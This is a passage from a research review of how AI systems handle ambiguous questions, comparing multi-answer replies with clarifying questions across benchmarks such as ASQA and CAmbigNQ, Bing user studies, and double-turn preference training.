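Exact match and Disambig-F1 do not penalize length. Stelmakh and colleagues also scored the top five Wikipedia passages unedited, about 1,000 words in total. These passages had a Disambig-F1 of 44.8, higher than the 39.0 of people who wrote their own answers without the list. A longer text gives the reading model more wrong answers to choose from, but here that effect was too weak to cancel the benefit of including more material.

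Only ROUGE-L discourages padding directly. Suppose a reply contains the entire human paragraph plus enough irrelevant text to make it *k* times as long. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/*k*, so

ROUGE-L = 2 / (*k* + 1)

If the reply is three times as long as the human paragraph, ROUGE-L is 0.5 and DR falls by 29%. Halving Disambig-F1, roughly equivalent to losing half of the answers, would lower DR by the same amount.

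The penalty is milder for real answers, which never match the human paragraph word for word. The top Wikipedia passage is about three times as long as the paragraph T5 generates from one passage. Its ROUGE-L is 24% lower but its Disambig-F1 is 22% higher, so the DR scores are close, at 28.1 for the passage and 29.2 for the paragraph.

ROUGE-L can also penalize an answer for being short. Amplayo and colleagues tried several ways of prompting PaLM, another Google model. Two of them had the same Disambig-F1, 25.3, but one averaged 41.9 words per answer and the other 62.4. The longer answers, which were close to the human average, had the higher ROUGE-L (34.5 against 32.3) and therefore the higher DR (29.6 against 28.6). A user would presumably prefer the same information in 20 fewer words. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for long documents, reports a similar problem with word-overlap scores in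 general. It gives each model the reference answer's word count so that differences in length affect the results less.

The skateboard question shows that a less focused answer can get a higher ROUGE-L score. T5's answer follows the human paragraph almost word for word, then adds two sentences about a skateboarder named Schaar, who was the eighth person to land a 900. PaLM gives the two relevant names in 48 words. T5 scores higher on ROUGE-L, although Amplayo and colleagues find PaLM's answer more concise and arguably more readable. They think T5 learned the annotators' format from thousands of training examples, whereas PaLM was given only a few. PaLM's answer wrongly dates Way's 900 to 1990 and calls him Australian, when he is American. Neither ROUGE-L nor Disambig-F1 has a separate penalty for such mistakes.

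Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that on ASQA, Claude 3.5 tended to give longer answers higher scores. The average scores from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 stayed fairly stable, but both models became less likely to give a low score as answers got longer. Human ratings did not show this pattern. Model judges may well be more robust to length than word overlap, as L-Eval found, but on ASQA they still scored long, weak answers too leniently.

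A medical benchmark tests this more directly, though not with ambiguous questions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested two recent models by asking for concise, default or detailed answers and scoring them against a list of criteria. From the concise to the detailed setting, the median answer became almost four times as long for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three times as long for Qwen3.8-Max, and both models' scores rose. Some of the increase may reflect better content, since a request for detail changes more than length. The paper also calculates scores adjusted for length, which the standard ASQA measures do not include.

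Extra length also makes factual errors more likely. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that when a model wrote biographies, 94.5% of the facts were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at around 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the longer biography contains between eight and nine times as many errors. Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge that their answer scores measure only recall. An invented reading lowers these scores only if it confuses the reading model or reduces the overlap with the human paragraph.

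A system can cover more readings without writing more. Sun and colleagues' best system wrote 63.5 words on average, about 10% fewer than a comparable T5 system, and still included more of the correct answers. Amplayo and colleagues' smallest PaLM model, with ordinary prompting, wrote 84.1 words and had a Disambig-F1 of only 9.2. Length raises the scores when the additional text contains correct answers, but the scoring penalizes the rest of that text too little.

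### Tree of Clarifications

A system has to find the readings before it can explain them. "What country has the most medals in Olympic history?" leaves open whether the user means the Summer or Winter Games, and whether they mean gold, silver or bronze medals. A system that finds only one of these ambiguities will miss some of the combinations. *Tree of Clarifications* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to look for readings repeatedly.

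The method first collects more than 200 Wikipedia passages with two search systems, and a ranking model picks the five most relevant. GPT-3 receives these with the question and five solved examples, then writes disambiguated questions and their answers, usually two to five at a time. For the Olympic question, one of these might be about the Winter Games.

The method then repeats the process for each disambiguated question. It ranks the passages again by their relevance to the new question, and GPT-3 tries to divide that question further. The question about the Winter Games could branch into separate questions about gold, silver and bronze. The method explores all the questions at one level before going deeper, because narrower questions are more likely to have only one reading. It stops once it has ten valid questions, reaches a maximum depth or fails three times in a row to add a question.

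Branching can drift away from what the user asked. From "Who is hosting the next world cup 2022?", GPT-3 produced a question about the 2018 tournament, whose correct answer is Russia. To remove such branches, the method shows GPT-3 the original question, the proposed answer and a relevant passage, and asks whether the answer could be correct. This check rejected Russia, but it can also reject good readings. In one case it discarded the American release date of a Dragon Ball Super episode, a valid answer to a question about when the episode was coming out.

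Before pruning, the method had 12,838 disambiguated questions, about 13.5 for each question in the development set. Removing duplicates left 10,598, and the check by GPT-3 left 4,239, about 4.5 per question. The accuracy of the short answers rose from 40.9 to 59.3, almost entirely because of the check. If too few questions remain, the method restores some of the pruned ones, starting with those closest to the original question.

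Finally, GPT-3 receives up to ten of the disambiguated questions with their answers, along with five passages, and writes one paragraph. For "What kind of series is Game of Thrones?", it wrote that several works share the title and gave the genre of the television series, the comic, the books and the board game. The paragraph is well organized, but hardly anyone who asks about a series wants to know the genre of a board game.

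| Method | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 24.2 | 36.0 | 29.5 |
| With passages | 31.1 | 39.6 | 35.1 |
| With passages and branching | 32.4 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| With passages, branching and pruning | 33.7 | 39.7 | 36.6 |

The complete method had the best DR on ASQA at the time, ahead of T5 with five passages at 33.7. Adding the passages raised DR by 5.6 points, while branching and pruning together added only another 1.5. In a sample of 100 questions, the 100 highest-ranked passages contained only 80.1% of the correct answers, and the top ten contained 64.2%.

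The extra rounds also take more computation and time. Kim and colleagues put the maximum at just under 20 calls to the language model per question, while a simple system needs one. *Diversify-verify-adapt* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method, run with GPT-4, averaged 5.5 rounds per question, with more than 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 1,200 of output. Each question took 53.1 seconds, compared with 18.9 seconds for a version that searched once and did not branch. The user may therefore wait longer for the reply than it would have taken to answer a clarifying question.

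With stronger models, the benefit of branching almost disappears. In and colleagues compared the two versions on four language models. Branching raised Disambig-F1 and lowered ROUGE-L on all four, and DR never improved. Branching probably finds additional readings, but the resulting paragraph looks less like what a person would write. Neither study lists paragraph lengths beside its scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from extra text.

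### Before and after Tree of Clarifications

A method from Amplayo and colleagues, now mainly of historical interest, had PaLM write a short list of the readings and their answers before it wrote the paragraph. Without access to Wikipedia, PaLM's DR rose from 24.0 with ordinary prompts to 29.6, although part of the gain came from choosing better examples. The method slightly lowered the DR of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

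Sun and colleagues prepared the readings in advance. They used T5 to generate questions from 21 million Wikipedia passages and checked that each passage answered its question, which left a database of 127 million distinct questions. For "Where is the home stadium of the Michigan Wolverines?", the database can supply one question about the football team and another about the basketball teams, which have different stadiums as their answers. A second T5 model wrote the paragraph from ten of these questions and five passages. Its DR was 35.6, compared with 33.7 for the passages alone. With ten passages and no questions, DR was only 33.2, so the explicit readings seem to have helped.

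DIVA, the method In and colleagues propose, is designed to get the benefits of branching without the repeated rounds. GPT-4 first identifies what makes the question ambiguous and drafts several likely readings. The system searches for passages about each reading and drops those that have little to do with most of the readings. For each reading, GPT-4 then checks whether the remaining passages contain an answer. The language model writes its paragraph from these passages if they answer at least one reading, and otherwise relies on its own knowledge.

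The last step is useful because searching with the original question often misses some of the answers. In et al. found that such a search returned every annotated answer for only 34.6% of ASQA questions and none of them for 15.7%. When the passages contained none of the answers, models did better without the passages.

| Method with GPT-4 | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
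| No passages | 38.5 | 39.0 | 38.7 | 5.9 |
| One search | 39.6 | 41.5 | 40.6 | 18.9 |
| Tree of Clarifications | 41.8 | 38.5 | 40.1 | 53.1 |
| DIVA | 42.0 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 27.1 |

DIVA has the best scores and takes about half as long as Tree of Clarifications. But it beats a single search by only 1.6 points, and differences of that size can come from the scoring software. For the same T5 system, Stelmakh and colleagues report a DR of 33.7 and Amplayo and colleagues report 32.1, because their ROUGE-L scores differ. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one might need less help to think of the readings.

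*Agentic Verification for Ambiguous Query Disambiguation* (2025) tests a system called VERDICT on ASQA's development questions and measures how many readings the system proposes and how many of the annotators' readings it finds.

DIVA's DR of 42.2 nearly matches the 42.3 scored by people who wrote without AmbigQA's list. People with the list reached 61.8, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from knowing which readings the annotators had chosen. Similarly, PaLM's DR rose by up to 8.8 points when Amplayo and colleagues told it how ASQA divides each question. For "What do you call animals live in water?", the human paragraph distinguishes freshwater from saltwater animals, whereas PaLM had distinguished animals with gills from animals with lungs. A system can lose points for dividing a question differently, even if its division would have suited the user.

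ASQA also contains only ambiguous questions, so a system never loses points for finding several readings in a question that has only one. Tree of Clarifications tries to divide every question. For "Who was the highest-paid NBA player in the 2017-2018 season?", it wrote one question about salary and another about total earnings, and gave LeBron James as the answer to both. Kim and colleagues suggest treating a question as unambiguous if the method can't divide it or prunes every branch. In and colleagues suggest that a practical system should first decide whether a question is ambiguous, and use a method such as DIVA only if it is.

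## CAmbigNQ: which approach people say they prefer

In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between getting every answer and being asked a clarifying question. The people who judged ASQA's paragraphs were not given that choice. Lee and colleagues argue that a list of every answer is unsuitable for most real systems, which communicate through speech or small screens, so their dataset, CAmbigNQ, adds a clarifying question to each of 5,653 ambiguous questions from AmbigNQ.

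Each clarifying question in CAmbigNQ names a category and then gives one option per reading. For example, the clarifying question for "When did the £20 note come out?" is "Which series: F, E variant, or E?" InstructGPT wrote the first drafts from AmbigNQ's disambiguated questions, and seven student editors corrected 72% of the drafts. The draft for the banknote question had left out the E variant. The options are the only valid replies, so a user who means something else has no way to say so.

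### The preference test

Before building a system, Lee and colleagues checked whether people wanted clarifying questions. They picked 100 ambiguous questions, 20 each with two, three, four, five, and six or more readings. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each question, imagining that they had put it to a search engine and were reading the reply on a smartphone. They chose between answering a short clarifying question before seeing the correct answer and seeing all possible answers one after another. They could rate the two equal if it was really difficult to judge, and they had to give a reason.

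A majority of the three workers preferred the clarifying question for 59 of the 100 questions and the full set of answers for 33. The other 8 had no majority. All three preferred the clarifying question for 23 questions and the full set for 5.

| Readings | Majority for the clarifying question | Majority for all answers | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
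| 4 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 5 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 6 or more | 55% | 35% | 10% |

Questions with many readings are much more common in this sample than in CAmbigNQ as a whole, where about half the questions have only two. Weighting the groups to match the dataset changes the preferences little, to 63% for the clarifying question and 34% for the full set.

Workers who preferred the clarifying question mostly described it as easy to use, concise and interactive, and liked its clear guidance. Those who preferred the full set found it more specific and thought it addressed the question more clearly.

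Lee and colleagues conclude that people don't want the full set of answers when a question has many readings. They base this on the five unanimous votes for the full set, which were all on questions with two or three readings. The majority votes don't show the same pattern, though the conclusion is plausible because more readings mean more text. The full set won slightly more often with six or more readings than with two, and the clarifying question did best with two, when the list of answers is shortest. Each group has only 20 questions, so these differences could easily be chance.

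The votes may not have depended much on which ambiguous question workers were judging. If every worker had a 60% chance of choosing the clarifying question for any example, all three would choose it for about 22 questions in 100 (0.6³) and all three would choose the full set for about 6 (0.4³), which is close to the actual 23 and 5. The test is therefore better evidence of a general preference than of which questions call for clarification. That preference also comes from a fairly small group of at most 60 people, since workers judged questions in batches of five.

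### What the workers were comparing

The workers were judging a description of an exchange about somebody else's question. They didn't need the answer themselves, and they never had to wait for a second reply or find that the options left out what they meant. People may well like the idea of being asked clarifying questions more than they like answering them every day.

The instructions also favoured the clarifying question by stating that it would lead to "the correct answer", which assumes that the user's reading is among the options and that the system answers it correctly. They described the full set only as all possible answers.

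The full set also had an awkward format. In one example, the question is who plays Tate on the soap opera Days of Our Lives. The clarifying question lists four time periods in one line, while the full set repeats the whole question for each period, as in "Did you mean... Who plays tate on days of our lives in 2016-18?" Workers never saw a short labelled list or a well-written paragraph like those in ASQA.

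A list that puts each answer next to a short label ("1932 film: Howard Hawks; 1983 film: Brian De Palma") would remove most of the difference in length. In CAmbigNQ's test set, the average clarifying question has 17.8 words, including 3.4 options of 4.1 words each. The correct answers average 2.6 words, so someone who replies to the question reads about 20 words. The labelled list would need about 3.4 × (4.1 + 2.6), or 23 words. The difference is small because a clarifying question with options also has to name every reading, and leaves out only the extra answers. Workers who chose the clarifying question for being concise were probably reacting in part to the repeated questions in the alternative.

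### How often the clarified answer was right

Lee and colleagues then built the kind of system the workers had preferred, using the language models BERT and BART. It classifies a question as ambiguous or not, generates a clarifying question and gives an answer for each option. The best version had a precision of 43.2 and a recall of 19.9, for an F1 of 27.3, even though the scoring gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct text.

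Each step added errors. BERT correctly judged whether a question was ambiguous only 64% of the time. Given questions already known to be ambiguous, BART offered 2.0 options on average, compared with 3.4 in the human-edited versions, so many users would not have found the reading they meant. Even with the human-edited clarifying questions, the answers were poor, with an F1 of 55.8, and BART often gave the same answer to different options.

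The end-to-end score isn't directly comparable with those of systems that list every answer, because the tasks differ. BERT and BART are also far weaker than current models. But in a further test, Lee and colleagues removed the ambiguity by giving ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, the original question, the human-edited clarifying question and the user's choice. Its reply contained a correct answer only 50.8% of the time. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on conversations with several turns, also identifies answering after clarification as the bottleneck.

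Wrong answers would also make a list worse, but the user might notice some of them. If a system gives the same director for both Scarface films, a list shows the two identical answers side by side. If the system asks a clarifying question instead, the user sees only one of them and has no reason to doubt it.

### Clarifying questions in web search

Better evidence on real searches comes from Microsoft's Bing. For some searches, it shows a clarifying question with up to five clickable options above the normal results. Zamani, Dumais and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval*, first tried this feature with five people, who found it convenient. Irrelevant questions didn't bother them, probably because the search results were still good. Another 24 people then used it for their everyday searches for two weeks and rated it 9.14 out of 10. Some said it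 made them confident that Bing understood what they wanted.

The same researchers ran a week-long experiment with 2.5 million users in each of two groups. One group saw a clarifying question above the options, and the other saw the fixed heading "select one to refine your search". The question attracted 48.57% more clicks. This shows that the wording matters, but both groups had the same options and the same quality of search results.

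Lee and colleagues cite this work on Bing as consistent with their own test, but Bing's users could ignore the clarifying question and still get their results. A chat assistant that asks first gives users no answer until they reply. Bing's design is arguably closer to giving several answers with an optional question attached, since search engines often include results for several readings.

People also used clarifying questions less when their search was ambiguous. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) studied more than 74 million occasions on which Bing showed a clarifying question. The click rate was 0.70 times the average for ambiguous searches and 1.52 times the average for searches on one topic with several aspects, such as "headaches". The researchers suggest that the top result often covers the most likely meaning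 of an ambiguous search, so users go straight to it. If so, a good guess at the meaning removes much of the need to ask.

When people used Bing's clarifying questions, they clicked more than one option 7.3% of the time. Many of them probably wanted to explore several possibilities, which a single response covering multiple readings would have let them do without going back and forth. Dissatisfaction, judged by signs such as quickly rewording a search, was also 16.6% lower in sessions where people used the feature than in Bing searches overall. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't fully fair, because Bing shows clarifying questions for only some searches.

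The quality of the question also matters. Trained annotators rated only 6.4% of Bing's clarifying questions and options as good and 86.5% as fair, mostly because they could think of a meaning that the options left out. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023) tested the effects of quality in a large user study. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later summarized the study as finding that good questions improved people's searches and poor ones got in the way.

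### Voice and small screens

Zamani, Dumais and colleagues argue that clarifying questions are especially useful on voice assistants and small screens, where people can't easily look through a long list of results. They cite a study of voice search in which Kiesel and colleagues concluded that users like being asked to clarify. But users who like being asked may still prefer a short spoken reply that gives several answers, and the workers who judged CAmbigNQ's examples only imagined a phone screen.

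The argument is also stronger for a page of search results than for a sentence with two names. "Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film, and Brian De Palma directed the 1983 remake" takes 14 words. Asking "Do you mean the 1932 film or the 1983 film?", hearing "the 1983 one" and replying "Brian De Palma" takes 16 words and two pauses, so asking saves no time even by voice when there are two short answers. A spoken list of six readings is hard to remember, but so is a question with six options. An open question such as "Which film do you mean?" would be shorter.

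### Are people willing to answer questions?

In two studies by Bernadette Tix, people answered clarifying questions about their own requests. Tix and Binsted's *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution* reports the pilot, in which eight people requested short documents, such as letters, from a system based on GPT-3.5. The system asked three questions, then wrote one version using the answers and another using only the original request. Over 14 runs, the two versions got similar ratings. Both averaged 4.31 out of 5 for overall quality, and for usefulness the averages were 3.77 with the answers and 3.69 without.

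The participants didn't seem to mind the questions. They gave an average of 4.69 out of 5 to a statement that they would answer follow-up questions if this led to better results. That statement is easy to agree with because it assumes better results, and in the pilot the results were hardly better. The reported average for finding the questions annoying is 0.54, which is impossible on the stated scale of 1 to 5, so only the general direction of that result is usable.

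Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 65 people, 71 documents and more thought-provoking questions. This time people preferred the version that used their answers in 41 cases and the other version in 25, with no preference in 5. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because only the prompt for the version that used their answers included an instruction to add creative, original insights. Of the participants, 84% were willing to answer questions for better results and 59% disagreed that the questions were annoying.

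In the same survey, 78% liked getting two versions to choose from instead of only the one the system thought best. This slightly supports giving multiple answers, although the two versions were not answers to different readings. Letters also leave much more open than factual questions do, so someone who wants a letter to an estranged friend has a lot to explain, while someone asking about Scarface may only need to give a year.

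The effort of replying also depends on the form of the question. In a user study in *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), software asked people questions to work out which program they wanted. People answered multiple-choice questions slightly faster and 38% more accurately than questions that made them supply the correct output for an example. Saparina and Lapata favour letting users pick one of the listed readings or write their own, which would at least help users whose reading isn't listed.

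### Satisfaction, reading time and missed errors

A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that directly compares multi-answers with clarifying questions on satisfaction, reading time or effort. The closest, by Zheng and colleagues, compares answers given with and without clarifying questions. They gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation of about 200 words. The other half got a recommendation straight away, and a program picked their unstated preferences at random, much like a best guess.

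| Measure | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time deciding whether to use it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Mental effort of evaluating it (out of 7) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

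The difference in mental effort was not statistically significant. People who answered questions saved about 46 seconds on reading and deciding, but that excludes the time they spent on the questions, so the whole exchange may not have been faster. Only 17% of them agreed that answering took extra effort.

The most worrying result, in the last row of the table, is that people were more likely to accept faulty recommendations after answering questions. Two of every three recommendations were faulty, meaning that they broke a stated requirement. One example was a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once a system has asked about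 something and followed the answer, people may feel that the matter is settled.

The same could happen with factual questions. A user who says they mean the 1932 Scarface and is wrongly told that Brian De Palma directed it may trust the answer more because the system asked a clarifying question. Nobody seems to have tested whether people check more carefully when they see the answers for both films side by side.

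## Double-turn preferences: judging a reply by what follows it

Developers usually train chat models on preference data. Raters see a conversation with two possible next replies and mark the one they prefer, and the model learns to write replies like the preferred ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this training discourages clarifying questions. A rater who compares "Brian De Palma" with "Do you mean the 1932 film or the 1983 film?" sees a complete answer next to an unfinished exchange and can't tell whether the question would have led to a better answer.

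Their example is "Who is the highest paid football player?", which they put to three chatbots in May 2024. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet answered about soccer and Gemini about American football, and none gave an answer for the other sport. GPT-4 and Claude each used more than 100 words to list five soccer players, so even a long reply can be a best guess at a single reading.

### Labelling a reply by its outcome

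Zhang and colleagues propose *double-turn preferences*, which rate a reply only after the conversation has continued. They start with a question and its annotated answers and create one simulated user for each answer. For the Scarface question, one user expects "Howard Hawks" and the other "Brian De Palma". The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question, a second model gives a final answer based on that reply, and a program checks whether it is the answer the user expected. With *k* users,

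score of a clarifying question = (number of users who get their expected answer) / *k*

Everyone gets the same direct answer, so its score is the share of users who expected it. If it ties with a clarifying question, the direct answer wins because it saves a turn. The table shows how this might work for three possible replies.

| First reply | User who expects Hawks gets | User who expects De Palma gets | Score |
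|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you mean the 1932 film or the 1983 film?" | Howard Hawks | Brian De Palma | 2/2 |
| "Brian De Palma" | Brian De Palma | Brian De Palma | 1/2 |
| "Do you mean the director or the producer?" | Brian De Palma | Brian De Palma | 1/2 |

The question about the year ranks first, and the tie-break puts the direct answer ahead of the question about the producer. Direct preference optimization, a training method, then makes the higher-ranked reply in each pair more probable relative to the other.

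Human raters could produce these labels, but Zhang and colleagues used simulated users throughout. Unlike a real person asking a factual question, the simulated users had access to the expected answer. In the tests, a simulated user's reply counted as a failure if it contained that answer, but it could still contain a hint.

The expected answers in preference training come from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions with short answers. Only about 10% of its training questions have more than one distinct answer, so most of the roughly 70,000 questions used at this stage probably had a single simulated user. For those questions, the label shows whether a clarifying question led to the right answer, not whether it separated two readings.

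Annotators who gave different answers did not always read the question differently. NQ-Open has two answers for the weight of a 2004 Chevy Cavalier, one in kilograms and one in pounds. If each answer is assigned to a simulated user, asking "Kilograms or pounds?" beats giving either figure alone, although a reply with both figures would be quicker for both users.

Before the preference training, the models learned to write clarifying questions from 8,000 examples written by GPT-4. Half started from the answers in AmbigQA and half from answers that Meta's Llama 2 had guessed. Some guesses produced strange readings. For "who won the red army or the white army", the clarifying question is whether the user means the Russian Civil War or a specific battle, and "the white army" is the answer for the battle. The guesses still helped, as the Llama 2 system ended up with an F1 of 32.8 after training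 on both halves, compared with 25.9 on the AmbigQA half alone.

### Better answers for an extra turn

Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous and had 3.7 answers on average. GPT-4 simulated the users. The F1 score compares the answers received by all of a question's users with the annotated answers. An answer that follows a clarifying question counts only if it reaches the user who expected it.

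| System | Turns by the system | Llama 2 (F1) | Llama 3 (F1) | Gemma (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one answer | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Gives several sampled answers | 1 | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, one-turn preferences | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, double-turn preferences | About 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

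The one-turn preferences come from Starling, a *reward model* (a model that learns from preference data to score replies) trained on over 3.8 million one-turn comparisons. Double-turn preferences beat Starling's by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Both versions ask a clarifying question every time, so the improvement comes from asking more useful questions.

But the double-turn labels also rely on the annotated answers to the training questions, whereas Starling is a general-purpose judge without an answer key. Some of the gain may come from the key rather than the extra turn. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that has the key and looks a turn ahead, but ranks clarifying questions by how probable they make the correct answers. It did better than Starling on Llama 3 and Gemma but worse on Llama 2, so looking ahead with a key doesn't guarantee an improvement.

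Llama 3's F1 also rose on questions with only one answer, from 31.2 with direct answers to 42.9 with double-turn training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the original question is unambiguous. Part of the gain may come from simulated users who know the answer and give hints that real users couldn't.

These systems use one model to ask the clarifying question and another to answer afterwards. Merging the two into one model lowered F1 by 1.9 to 4.1 points. *Clarification Is Not Enough* also found that the two skills develop separately. Fine-tuning quickly taught a model when to ask, but its final answers remained much less accurate, even when it had chosen correctly whether to ask.

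### Deciding when to ask

The last row of the table is for models that can either ask a clarifying question or answer directly. The Llama 2 version answered 44% of questions directly. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a baseline that answered the same share directly but picked the questions at random. The trained model recognized when a direct answer was enough with 61.9% accuracy, against 55.4% for the baseline. Its F1 was less than one point higher (24.3 against 23.4).

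The model's choices matched AmbigQA's ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, barely more than the random baseline's 52.1%. A separate model trained on those labels reached 59.0% but had a slightly lower F1 (23.9). Matching the labels isn't quite the goal, since asking about an ambiguous question does little good if the system can't use the reply. Zhang and colleagues think their model had learned not to ask in some of those cases.

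Llama 2 still had a much higher F1, 32.8, when it always asked. F1 alone gives no reason to answer directly. The method penalizes asking only through the tie-break, whereas Berant and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question and each word.

### What the scoring does to a multi-answer

In the task set by Zhang and colleagues, the first reply is either a clarifying question or one short answer. They leave replies with several answers to future work, though they think such replies could suit questions with few readings.

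The closest their experiment comes to testing a multi-answer reply is the row for several sampled answers. The model answers the same question 20 times, and the program keeps the most frequent answers, as many as the annotators found. On ambiguous questions this raised F1 by only 0.4 to 1.1 points over a single answer, even though the program was given that number and didn't have to match answers to readings. This is weak evidence about how a real multi-answer reply would do, because repeated guesses from a model trained to give one answer are a poor substitute for identifying the readings and answering each.

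The labelling rule would put a multi-answer at a disadvantage if one were among the candidates, because it requires an exact match with the expected answer. "Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film, and Brian De Palma directed the 1983 remake" matches neither name exactly. The next table shows average scores for the Scarface question under three possible rules, assuming both readings are equally likely.

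| Scoring rule | "Brian De Palma" | Both directors, with years | Asks which film, then answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden reading, user picks out the answer | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| One hidden reading, exact match | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Several valid readings, recall | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Partial credit for matching words doesn't help the multi-answer much. The user who expects De Palma needs three of its 14 words, and the user who expects Hawks needs two. The multi-answer's word-level F1 is 0.35 for the first user and 0.25 for the second. The average, 0.30, is still lower than the best guess's score.

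When the user can pick out the right part and all readings are equally likely, a multi-answer's average score equals its recall, because each reading it covers satisfies an equal share of users. The two scores differ when one reading is more common. If nine users in ten mean the 1983 film, naming only De Palma gets an average score of 0.9, and including Hawks adds just 0.1. Recall gives half the marks for each director, however common each reading is. It also gives a clarifying question too little credit, since the conversation ends with one name. Zhang and colleagues avoid that problem by pooling the answers that different users receive.

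Changing the matching rule could reverse what a model learns from their method. If a direct reply counted as correct whenever the user could find the expected answer in it, the multi-answer and the question about the year would both score 2/2, and the tie-break would favour the multi-answer. A model trained this way would learn to ask only when asking satisfied more users than listing the answers did. Like a model trained on recall alone, it could also learn to add extra answers to its lists. Saparina and Lapata, who train a model to answer every reading, use both a precision reward and a recall reward.

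More recent benchmarks also tend to score assistants against a single hidden reading. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an assistant 1 point if it settles on that reading and 0 otherwise, then subtracts penalties for length and unhelpful questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate, settling on the right reading in 84% of conversations, and asked 1.4 questions on average.

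This benchmark gives no separate credit for covering several readings. One set of instructions that Ta and colleagues tested uses the question "Where is the City-County Building?" and tells the assistant to ask for the location, "not answer all possibilities". They also kept only questions for which they considered clarification natural, such as one about the cast of Red Dust, a title several films share. They dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because nearly everyone would mean the footballer. The results show how well models clarify when clarification is appropriate, but they can't show whether a short list of answers would have served the user just as well.

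### One-turn ratings and long replies

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) argued in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* that one-turn ratings may discourage clarifying questions and encourage multi-answers when requests leave out important details. They defined a *hedge* as a reply with many answers, each conditional on something the user had not specified, which makes it a kind of multi-answer. They suggested that raters like long replies because these cover all the possibilities, but users have to read them. Raters who judge one turn also rarely see the benefit of a clarifying question, which comes in a later turn.

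Like Zhang and colleagues, they offered this as a conjecture and did not examine how any company had trained its model. Their tests of GPT-4 support only part of it. GPT-4 hedged more often when requests were vaguer, but at every level of vagueness it mostly answered directly. For the vaguest requests, the direct answers were also the longest replies, and the extra length often came from explanations and additional recommendations rather than hedging.

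Herlihy and colleagues also compared the replies in simulated requests for film recommendations, where each user had up to four requirements and revealed only some of them. Hedges scored lower than direct answers, but the score was the average quality of every film in the reply. Scored this way, a reply that names both Scarface directors would get half marks from every user, because each user needs only one of the names. A person who can skip the irrelevant films loses only some reading time, so the low score is weak evidence against hedging.

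In 2024, Herlihy and colleagues addressed the problem by prompting GPT-4 to ask about important missing details, which improved its recommendations for simulated users. Zhang and colleagues then made the extra turn part of how replies are labeled for preference, and Ta and colleagues now score whole conversations. Herlihy and colleagues also called for studies of whether real users would answer the questions. Zheng and colleagues ran one of the few experiments since then that measure how people respond, but it did not include a reply that answered every plausible reading.

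Current evidence suggests that people slightly prefer longer replies. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both replies carefully and may go by length or formatting instead. This warning is not based on a measurement.

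People also sometimes choose the shorter reply. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set drawn from a public collection of 140,000 comparisons. It contains only votes in which people rejected a reply that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. Because the test set includes only these votes, it doesn't show how common they are.

Instructions to raters can favour a multi-answer without favouring length itself. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) say that length should usually not affect a rater's ranking, although it may break a tie. Raters should mark down short answers that omit important information and replies padded with irrelevant details. A rater who notices the ambiguity could therefore mark down "Brian De Palma" for leaving out the 1932 film, while a rater who knows only the 1983 film might mark down a list because the mention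 of Hawks looks like padding.

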